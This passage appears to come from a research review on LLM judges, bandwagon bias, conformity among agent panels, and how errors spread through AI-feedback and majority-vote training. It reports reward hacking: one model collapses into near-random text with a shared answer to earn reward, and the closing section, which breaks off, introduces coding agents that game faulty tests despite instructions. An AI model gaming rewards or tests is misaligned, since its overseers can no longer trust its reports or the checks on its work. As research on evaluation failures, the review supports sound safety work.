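In the word-matching game described by NERDS, chance matters most in small groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied large groups with less computation in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each of two words after every possible recent history, then simulated the game from these probabilities.

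In small groups, a word that gained a slight lead by chance soon filled most agents' memories, and the group settled on it within a few rounds. In larger groups, chance leads were smaller relative to the group, and how the model responded to its recent history decided the outcome. Groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest of the four group sizes shown, and in 72%, 98% and 100% of runs as group size increased.

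Llama 3.1 agents individually favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models with almost identical individual preferences could also settle on different words. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

A large group of raters could likewise pick the same winner in every influence world, and that winner could still differ from the one independent raters would pick. But the game rewards agreement, so it can't show how often this happens among judges.

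### Why the traders resisted

The traders ignored a crowd they could see, while agents that rated films or recommended songs followed one. Researchers have tested only some of the possible reasons for this difference.

Price changes are the easiest explanation to rule out for why the models did not herd. When Hansen and Lee fixed the price at 50, the models still followed their own signals in over 99% of decisions. Prices could have mattered because in an ordinary market they already reflect earlier trades, so copying those trades brings no advantage. A song's download count does not remove the advantage of copying in this way.

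The traders also knew how accurate their evidence was. A model can easily calculate with a stated accuracy of 70%, but an agent that has read some lyrics has only an impression to go on. Hansen and Lee used the same 70% throughout, so their experiment doesn't test whether this difference matters. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) comes closer. Its models saw decisions by other people or AI systems, along with a private clue that was right 66.7% of the time in a medical task, 55% in a legal one and 70% in an investment one. Soffer and colleagues list it among the studies in which conformity increased with difficulty or uncertainty, which suggests that stating the accuracy is not enough to prevent conformity. However, each accuracy level came with a different topic, so the design can't fully separate their effects.

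Having a correct answer does not explain the contrast either, because models in the peer-answer experiments often abandoned correct answers. Whether a model can work out the answer for itself may matter more. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning reduced conformity. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, reasoning cut the share of right answers lost to a unanimous wrong group from 64% to 37%, but it also made models less willing to accept useful corrections. Giving the same agents the same popularity counts for both checkable questions and matters of taste would test this directly, but no experiment covered here does so.

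Models may also recognise textbook experiments from their training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that frontier models immediately identified the purpose of a herding test in which they saw how many agents had chosen each answer. When the researchers replaced the counts with a round-table discussion, herding fell considerably and in some cases disappeared. This suggests that familiarity with a test can increase herding, but the discussion also changed how agents learned one another's views, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

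Familiarity is a less convincing explanation for the traders. A model that had recalled the textbook solution would have herded when the price was fixed, and none did. The reversed colours show that some models relied on learned associations, but they don't show that those models recognised the experiment. Hansen and Lee could test recognition more directly by keeping the probabilities and payoffs but replacing the market with an unfamiliar story.

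The results may also depend on how Hansen and Lee asked the question. Each trader had to say what it would do on a white signal and on a blue one, which draws attention to the signal and may make two different answers seem natural. A judge in a rating system forms one impression of an output and gives one verdict. Hansen and Lee did not run a version in which each trader saw only the signal it had received.

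## Model-graded evaluation: judges shown a majority view or an earlier score

Most grading prompts contain a task, one or more answers and the criteria for judging them. Earlier ratings can also get into the prompt. Someone may add a claim about what most people prefer, or software may carry over a score from a previous round. A cheaper model or a human reviewer may have screened the answer and left a verdict. If several judges confer, each one reads the others' verdicts and comments. Developers also add graded examples to show a judge how strict to be, and these can shift the grade even though they rate other answers.

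Some developers deliberately include ratings in the judge's prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a prompt that includes a similar question with a scored answer, so that the judge uses the scale more consistently. The judge scores that example once, then sees the score while grading each of four candidate answers. A mistake in that score could affect all four grades, although it might not change their order.

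### Testing for bandwagon bias

Bandwagon bias is an LLM judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of a claim that most others prefer it. To test for it, researchers ask a judge which of two answers is better and record the verdict. They then send the same prompt with one extra sentence, such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better". This claim is made up, so it gives the judge no reason to change its verdict. The researchers repeat this for a few hundred pairs and count how many verdicts changed.

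The test of showing judges a made-up majority view comes from CoBBLEr, a set of bias tests that Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They had 16 models compare one another's answers to 50 questions and showed them a made-up statistic, such as "85% believe that System Star is better". They counted a judge as influenced if it chose the answer from the system named in the statistic, and compared how often this happened with the 25% they expected from random choice. This count includes cases where the judge would have chosen the same answer without the statistic.

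Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, solved that problem by comparing each verdict with the one the same judge gave without the claim. Their benchmark, CALM, covers twelve biases and reports a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same.

A high robustness rate can still be misleading. If the false majority always backs the worse answer, a judge that already preferred that answer looks robust because the claim supports its existing choice. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore count only the pairs that a judge got right before they added the claim. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, started with 500 pairs for each of twelve biases. They then used a strong model to remove pairs in which adding the bias had changed which answer was better. They tested eleven judges that write out a verdict and seven that only return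 a score, and found consistent biases in both kinds, with large differences between individual judges.

A judge may also change its verdict by chance when it sees the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026) sent every original prompt twice to measure this. They then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when they added the claim. If the claim changes 12 verdicts in 100 and repetition changes 5, the claim's effect is 7 in 100.

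### How current judges respond to a false majority

Lukassen and colleagues compared LLM judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They showed them 439 pairs of answers with a claim that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse answer. They called a judge biased if the whole 95% confidence interval for the claim's effect lay above 5 verdicts in 100.

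By this standard, five of the eight typed decision models had a bandwagon bias, but none of the five LLM judges from 2026 did, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is good evidence that a bare claim about popularity now has little effect on capable LLM judges when they compare two answers. The effect may not be zero, since Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, which was too close to the threshold to count.

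Two of the typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of that same Qwen model, and they changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100. Converting the model from writing text to returning probabilities therefore seems to have made it much easier to sway. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was the additional training, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation. The typical LLM judge costs 37 times as much as the typical typed decision model, so a company with millions of outputs to grade has a strong reason to choose the more easily swayed judge.

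Counting changed verdicts also misses smaller shifts. On about a fifth of the prompts in the bandwagon test, the typical typed decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 10 percentage points. That shift would affect a later stage that used the probability as a score, but not one that received only the verdict.

Close verdicts changed most often. In most of the bias tests, a typed decision model changed 30% of the verdicts it had given with a probability below 60%, compared with 3% of those above 90%. This fits the peer-answer experiments, in which models gave up their answers more readily when they were uncertain.

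Reasoning before the verdict seems to help, but less than the headline figures suggest. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the small model Qwen3 4B with and without its reasoning mode. With a false majority in the prompt, the model kept 91.8% of its verdicts with reasoning and 86.6% without.

The same experiment included a control, an irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants volunteering at an animal shelter. With that sentence in the prompt, the model kept 93.8% of its verdicts with thinking and 89.2% without. The false majority changed more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence did, but only by 2.0 percentage points with thinking and 2.6 without. Thinking therefore helped mostly by making the model more consistent in general, and very little by making it resist the majority.

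A similar correction applies to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), such judges kept their verdicts in the bandwagon test 7.0 percentage points more often than ordinary judges. But they were also 6.9 points more consistent when given the same prompt twice, so chance could account for nearly all of the difference.

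*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models and ordinary ones showed similar resistance to false majorities on questions of preference, but that reasoning models resisted them better on factual questions. In their written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and a related model often began with an independent assessment, then adjusted the criteria to favour the majority's choice.

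### A score from an earlier round

An earlier score is more likely than a claimed majority to be in a judge's prompt by accident, and it can decide whether an answer passes. In the experiment where Kapetanovic and colleagues attached random low scores to fixed texts, judges gave marks from 0 to 5, and a text needed at least 4 to be accepted. The low scores reduced the acceptance rate by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1, but had no clear effect for two of the Llama models.

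The size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average mark of 5.0 when shown no earlier score and about 4.4 when shown either 1.0 or 3.9. Part of the drop came from the prompt's description of the text as a revision, which on its own lowered the average to 4.8.

On a summarising task, GPT-4.1 behaved much more like the raters in the running-average model, who move a fixed fraction of the way towards the displayed number. Each extra point in the earlier score raised its mark by about 0.27. A fixed weight of 0.27 on the earlier score would have lowered the average mark by 0.47, close to the actual drop of 0.43. Two tasks are too few to show which pattern is more common, but they show that one model can follow both.

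Marks fell even when a text had a checkable answer. Across all eight judges, the average mark fell by 0.34 for factual answers, slightly more than for summaries or creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews.

An accurate earlier score can also improve a judgement. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had three models review 98 health research papers on the scale from 1 to 4 used in the UK's national assessment of university research. Giving the models the human experts' score raised agreement with the experts from 64% to 84% for Llama 3.1 405B. The smallest gain, from 49% to 55%, was in a setting that used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

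To test whether the models simply copied, Preiss and Yang also suggested each of the four possible scores in turn. The final score matched the suggestion in 31.9% of cases. A model that ignored the suggestions and always gave a paper the same score would have matched 25% of the time, so exact copying was rare. Suggested and final scores correlated at 0.32, which points to a moderate influence.

In the setting with the smallest gain, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 69 of its 150 wrong scores when it was shown expert scores. The accuracy figures imply that about 51 of its 144 right scores became wrong, even though the prompt contained the right score. Random variation between runs probably explains many of the changes in both directions.

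The written reviews changed along with the scores. When a low score rose to match the experts', the new review usually contained more praise and less criticism. When a high score fell, the new review usually put less emphasis on the paper's novelty. If a later judge received both the score and the review, the review's reasons would look like independent support for the score, even though the suggested score had probably helped shape them.

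The models were also poor at finding the experts' criticisms. Their reviews covered less than a quarter of the weaknesses the experts listed for papers the models had scored too high, but more than three quarters of the strengths for papers they had scored too low. A low expert score therefore often did not lead the models to the experts' reasons for it.

### A false screening note

A judge that can run code, query a database or open files should be harder to mislead, because it can check the work itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with four such judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing a software bug or moving data into a new database.

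Each judge assessed every case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the three assessments with an added note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The judges could still inspect everything, and automatic checks established the right answer.

The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of data had reached the new database but still failed the work. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about 10% of correct verdicts.

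This qualifies the idea that models conform less when they can work out the answer for themselves. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each judge's work with and without the note. According to the panel, in 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The other two judges more often stopped looking too early or invented evidence. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Opus 4.7 was also on the panel and cast the deciding vote when all three members disagreed.

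The Claude judges were slightly more likely to give up a correct verdict in cases where they had taken more investigative steps, while the other two judges were less likely to. This doesn't show that investigating made the Claude judges more suggestible, because difficult cases may require more steps and also produce verdicts that are easier to overturn.

The note's effect depended on its source and wording. In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, a claim from a domain expert had the largest effect, and one from an earlier LLM judge had the smallest, though still substantial, effect. Notes that said "definitely" had more effect than notes that said "might". A note that named a reviewer but gave no opinion had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length, so the judge was responding to the stated verdict and not just to being told that someone had already reviewed the output.

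The notes also corrected some mistakes. Since a note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, it was right whenever the judge had been wrong. Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 18% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones. About a third of the corrections came from better investigation. Whether screening notes help overall depends on how often the screener is right when it disagrees with the judge.

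### Graded examples that shift a judge one way

Examples can change a judge's standards even when they contain no opinion about the answer it is grading. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a small Llama model four graded examples and asked it to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers the same and varied how many of the four examples were acceptances. Two people graded 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another model settled their disagreements.

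| Acceptances among the four examples | Judge's acceptance rate, first dataset | Judge's acceptance rate, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (two sets of examples) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human graders | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three acceptances among the judge's examples made it much more lenient, but three rejections did not make it stricter. The additional acceptances were mostly mistakes. On the first dataset, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7 with three acceptances, compared with 33 and 30 with three rejections. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so the accepting examples reinforced this tendency while the rejecting ones only offset it.

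The evidence for this asymmetry is weak, because each skewed ratio appeared in only one set of examples. The set with three acceptances also contained a different mix of questions. In a separate test with one example, scores were 5 to 7 percentage points higher when that example was an acceptance, which supports the direction of the effect. That test does not show whether a stronger skew towards rejection would make the judge stricter.

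If a pipeline drew its examples from answers that the same judge had recently accepted, the judge could become more and more lenient. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this. Earlier verdicts do not always make judges more lenient, however. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, false notes of failure led judges to reverse more correct verdicts than false notes of success did in four of the five types of task.

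### How many opinions a panel contains

Companies often try to make grading more reliable by taking a vote among several judges, but shared mistakes reduce the number of independent votes. The formula for the effective number of votes comes from the variance of the panel's average error. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The average error of n judges then has variance

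σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For m independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the formula:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. At that correlation, no panel can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 2, independent judges. At a correlation of 0.1, nine judges would be equivalent to 5 independent ones. Making judges' errors less alike can therefore help far more than adding judges.

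Although the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

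No one can know in advance which judge is best unless someone has already checked the judges against correct answers. Without such a check, using a panel protects against choosing the worst judge.

In a July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang found even higher correlations when the votes all came from one model. They asked the same judge to compare two answers one, three or five times and took the majority verdict. For the small Qwen3 1.7B, accuracy on a deliberately tricky test was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Its errors had a correlation of at least 0.94, so five votes gave about as much information as 1.05 independent votes.

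In this example, an accuracy of 46.3% is worse than guessing between two answers. Five independent votes from such a judge would have reduced accuracy to about 43%, so the correlation prevented harm here. More broadly, on the same test, predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the accuracy of these repeated-vote panels by 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that included the correlation typically missed it by 0.8 points. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

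A misleading prompt can also lead different judges to make similar errors. Across all their bias tests, Lukassen and colleagues found that largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of both typed decision models and LLM judges. If every judge on a panel received the same false screening note, many might make the same mistake without seeing one another's votes.

### When judges discuss before they vote

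Discussion lets judges share reasons, but it also shows them which verdict most of the panel favors. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how this affects a panel of seven models, each from a different provider. The judges first decided separately whether pieces of code were correct. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again. The right answer came from running the code on a full set of tests.

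After one round of discussion, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, but accuracy rose only slightly, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Of the judges that changed their verdict, 96.3% moved towards the majority they had seen.

Before the discussion, the panel was wrong about 24 of the 291 pieces of code, and in 16 of those cases at least one judge disagreed. After three rounds it was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. Reviewing only the cases where judges disagreed would therefore have caught most of the errors before the discussion but none afterwards.

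Shu also tested an outside check, which replaced one judge's vote with the result of running some of the tests. Replacing a single vote can change a seven-member majority only when the split is 4 to 3. The check corrected two verdicts before the discussion and none after it, because almost all the close splits had disappeared.

It would be easy to attribute all of this to herding, but Shu's controls show otherwise. For a common set of 280 pieces of code, the shares of unanimous verdicts were as follows:

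| What judges saw when they voted again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Separate first vote, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| A request to look again, with no other verdicts | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the increase came when judges looked again on their own. The real verdicts added about 6 percentage points and the reasons another 4. Agreement after discussion is therefore poor evidence that judges persuaded or copied one another. Judges with similar habits may correct their first impressions in similar ways, which is closer to correlated error than to herding.

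Of the judges that changed their verdicts after being shown random ones, 89.5% moved towards the random majority, which could reflect either herding or greater leniency on a second evaluation. Shu made each random verdict "correct" with a probability of 82%, to match the judges' real votes. Excluding ties, a majority of six such verdicts is "correct" about 99% of the time. Judges that became more lenient would therefore have appeared to move towards the majority even if it had not influenced them. Random verdicts split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect" would separate the two explanations.

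The sample also leaves out many of the hardest cases. Shu dropped a piece of code whenever the software could not extract a verdict from one of the judges' replies, and this happened most often when the panel was divided. But a smaller experiment with mathematics problems gave a similar result. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% after one round, and unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

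Other experiments found that discussion could make results worse. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), judges that discussed their scores until they reached a consensus ended up further from human scores than a single judge did. The main cause seemed to be the different roles the prompts assigned to the judges, rather than the sharing of scores. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) studied models that debated their own answers and found that debate reduced accuracy on a set of common-sense questions in every group, including some where strong models outnumbered weak ones.

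Yang and colleagues saw much larger improvements when they paired a weak judge with a strong one. The accuracy of pairs that included Qwen3 1.7B rose by about 30 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But when their software could not read a judge's first verdict, it counted it as a vote for answer A, and they did not record how often this happened. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from replacing these default votes with real ones.

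### When a shifted verdict is passed on

A shifted verdict can contribute to a cascade only if a later judge sees it. In the bandwagon tests, no judge saw another judge's verdict, so the tests measure only one step of a cascade.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a more realistic sequence of ratings, using data from a company that screens messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 reclassified 222 messages that an older model had mislabelled. It repeated the older model's mistake in 66% of cases when it couldn't see the earlier label and in 82% when it could. Most of the repeated mistakes were therefore errors that the two models shared anyway, but showing the label raised the repetition rate by 16 percentage points and cut the share of messages GPT-4.1 labelled correctly from 22% to 11%.

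A verdict can strongly affect the next judge but have little effect on later ones. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on its own, makes errors independently of the others, and sees only the verdict just before its own. When that verdict contradicts its own, the judge responds as Sonnet 4.6 did to the screening notes and abandons 18% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones. The second judge is then right 86% of the time if the first verdict is right and 66% if it is wrong. This 20-point gap shrinks to about 4 points for the third judge and less than 1 point for the fourth.

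The calculation changes if judges see a running tally. Lukassen and colleagues found that a claimed majority of 90% swayed every typed decision model more than a claimed majority of 60% did. If a few early judges made the same error, each later judge that joined them could make the tally more persuasive to the next. The error might then grow instead of fading, depending on how strongly judges respond to each additional vote and how often they still dissent.

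## Training on AI feedback: how an early preference can be reinforced

Training on AI feedback can carry a judge's error forward even if later judges never see the earlier verdict, whereas a running tally does so only if they read it. Training changes the model that writes the next outputs, so later judges see more of whatever earlier judges preferred.

### From one round to the next

AI-feedback training usually runs in rounds. The current model writes several candidate answers to each question, and an LLM judge chooses between pairs of them. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, to those choices. The usual formula for the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is

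P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the two scores. If the judge prefers A three times out of four, A's score ends up about 1.1 higher than B's. Next, the developer uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to move the original model towards answers that score well. The updated model writes the candidates for the next round. In a shorter version called direct preference optimisation, developers skip the reward model and train on the pairs themselves.

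If the judge's prompt includes labels from earlier rounds, the judge may anchor on them. Hiding the labels prevents that, but the new candidates still come from a model trained on them. If the judge prefers long answers, for example, the next round will contain more of them and fewer short ones to compare them with. If the same model is both writer and judge, each update may also change the judge's standards.

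When Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 an older model's labels, it repeated more of that model's labelling mistakes, so training on labels made this way could reinforce them. Researchers could measure this directly by having judges label the same pairs with and without the earlier labels, then training a copy of the model on each set. Experiments that train models on their own majority votes show what happens when one round's preferences shape the next, but they don't test the effect of seeing earlier labels, because the model generates each answer without seeing the others.

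### The model's own majority as the label

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without using the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the software takes the most frequent answer as the label, even if fewer than half of the responses gave it. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.

The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average accuracy across three maths tests and one science test rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly. The method helped less where the model had less prior knowledge. A smaller Qwen model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level of one maths test but only 17 on the hardest.

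A worked example shows how the same loop can go wrong. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer in 40% of its responses and the right answer in 35%, while the other 25% are scattered. The wrong answer becomes the label. If each round of training doubles the odds of the leading answer, and the others shrink in proportion, the shares change as follows:

| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
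|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

The right answer started only five points behind. No new evidence against it appeared, and the model never saw a vote count.

If the model had started out giving the right answer 40% of the time and the wrong one 35%, the same arithmetic would have raised the right answer to 84%. The loop makes the model's most common answer more common, so it helps when that answer is usually right.

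He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the rule behind this example. If the leading answer has share p, its share after a complete round is

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p), with k = e^(1/β),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The odds double when β is about 1.44. A single real update covers only part of this distance, so the share climbs more slowly. But as long as the same answer stays in front, its share approaches 100%. In a Pólya urn, by contrast, each new ball matters less than the one before, so the shares can settle anywhere.

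He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of votes. Training changed the correctness of the model's preferred answer on only three problems. On the other 22, it increased the model's confidence in the answer it started with.

### Luck at the start

A majority vote can pick a wrong answer because the model favours that answer, or because the answer happens to lead in a limited sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses these two causes separately. In its version of test-time reinforcement learning, each round turns the votes into preference pairs, in which a response with the majority answer is preferred to one without it.

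More samples reduce the effect of chance but don't fix a wrong preference. If a model gives the wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, the right answer would get more votes about 30% of the time with 64 samples, but only about 3% of the time with 1,000. Wang and colleagues therefore make updates more cautious when the vote is close, but this can't correct a confident error, because the votes look the same as for a confident right answer.

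Early luck can have permanent effects. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three small models by majority vote on multiple-choice questions with ten options. They counted a question as decided once the model gave one option a probability of 95%. They kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and no other option overtook the winner in any of the 1,792 decided questions.

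In their simulation of one question with two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. In nine runs out of ten, the lead changed hands for the last time long before the typical run was decided. For the simplest case, they show that the runner-up's chance of winning is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

g / (σ√η),

where g is the logarithm of the ratio between the two leaders' starting probabilities, σ measures the noise in the votes, and η is the size of the training steps. For shares of 40% and 35%, g is 0.13. Larger steps give luck more influence, because each small sample then moves the model further. By this formula, a runner-up with a 30% chance would have about a 40% chance if the steps were four times as large.

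In a real network, training on one answer also changes the probabilities of the others. Making an unpopular answer less likely can also make one of the leading answers less likely, so that its rival wins. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and used them to predict which answers would win. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a simpler statistical model they fitted to the actual results.

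An upset, where the initial leader loses, can be an improvement. For one of the models, the initial leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. Upsets were more common when many questions shared one model. The initial leader won 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions, compared with 83% when the researchers trained on each question separately.

### Why wrong labels often do little harm

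The loop in the worked example can make a model give its majority answer more consistently, but it can't correct a majority answer that is wrong. Yet after Zuo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on one maths test, its responses scored on average over 20 percentage points higher than its majority vote had before training. Something besides the votes on each separate question must have contributed to this improvement.

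One reason is that a wrong label still gives the correct reward of 0 to every wrong answer that differs from it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the majority label was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers varied so much that few matched a wrong label.

That 92% accuracy does not rule out reinforcing a wrong answer. *TRUER* (2026) points out that overall accuracy can stay high while the positive rewards go to wrong answers, because every wrong answer given a zero counts as correctly rewarded. Suppose 17% of responses give the leading wrong answer, 10% give the right answer, and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. If only the leading answer is rewarded, 73% of the rewards are correct, because the scattered answers rightly get zero. But if each round doubles the leading answer's odds, its share rises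 to 62% in three rounds.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a fuller explanation. During training, each question slightly changes weights that all the questions share. In a batch of typical size, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, so the other questions matter much more than its own label. In the first batch for one Qwen model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the researchers calculated that the combined update would make right answers more likely on 82% of them.

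Label errors that follow a common pattern add up, whereas unrelated errors largely cancel out. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels and measuring the cosine of the angle between the resulting update and the correct one. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. When the researchers instead flipped 20% by marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, it fell to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way reduced it to −0.13, which means the update pointed slightly in the wrong direction.

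This means that a judge's consistent preferences can harm AI-feedback training more than a larger number of unrelated mistakes. An off-the-shelf reward model scored 0.98 on the same measure, a small but detectable shortfall. Wilson and colleagues attribute it to the model's preference, on every question, for certain kinds of response, such as confident ones. By the same reasoning, judges that copied a shared preference for confident answers from earlier labels would reinforce it, while copying random mistakes might do little harm to training.

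Training on majority votes even corrected some wrong majorities. Of 134 hard maths problems that the model did not train on, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these had a right one after 20 training steps. Resampling the unchanged model would have corrected about a third as many. But training on true answers worked better. On the full test of 500 problems, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote labels and to 84.5% with true ones.

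These findings are compatible with the permanent wrong answers that Hwang and colleagues saw. They trained repeatedly on one question or a small fixed set, whereas Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per update and studied a short run. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors could accumulate if training keeps returning to the same questions. The worked example therefore describes repeated training on a few questions better than a short run through a large and varied set.

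### From early gains to collapse

Longer training on a large set can fail in another way. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes, using three sets of maths problems. With two of the sets, its accuracy on separate tests peaked at about the same level as when it trained on the true answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while its answers to the same problem suddenly agreed more often.

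The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earned the full reward because all its responses agreed. It is an extreme case of errors following a common pattern, since every question pushes the model towards the same shortcut. A similar collapse happened when the researchers trained for longer on one of the easier sets.

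*JURY-RL* (2026) explains how a common way of calculating rewards can speed up this loss of variety by penalizing dissenting responses more heavily as they become rarer. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If half of the responses agree, each of those gets +1 and each of the others gets −1. If 90% agree, each of those gets only +0.33 and each of the others gets −3.

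Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse by taking labels from the original model instead of the one in training. Performance was about as good, which suggests that having the updated model produce its own labels caused the instability. But a fixed labeller may make training less effective. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them reproduced far less of the update that true answers would have produced.

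He et al. found the same rise and fall in a smaller Qwen model, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with their most stable settings. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but failed with 512 or more. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority-vote training in three Qwen models.

Training can be stable even when the labels are wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to these problems but still improved on other maths tests. They suggest that training on such a small set changes the model's answers to particular problems without changing its general behaviour much. A developer who looked only at the other tests would see the improvement and miss the errors that training had reinforced.

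Several methods try to keep a model from learning a wrong answer that leads the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong. This could withhold the reward from the 40% leader in the worked example, but not from a wrong answer that the model already gives 90% of the time. *JURY-RL* checks the winning answer with a formal proof, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools. These checks add evidence that doesn't come from the votes, so they can also catch wrong answers with strong agreement.

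### Approval that spreads without training

An early approval can also spread through a group of agents whose models never change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems, each with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. In most of the experiments, they could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it rejected honest solutions and accepted improper ones.

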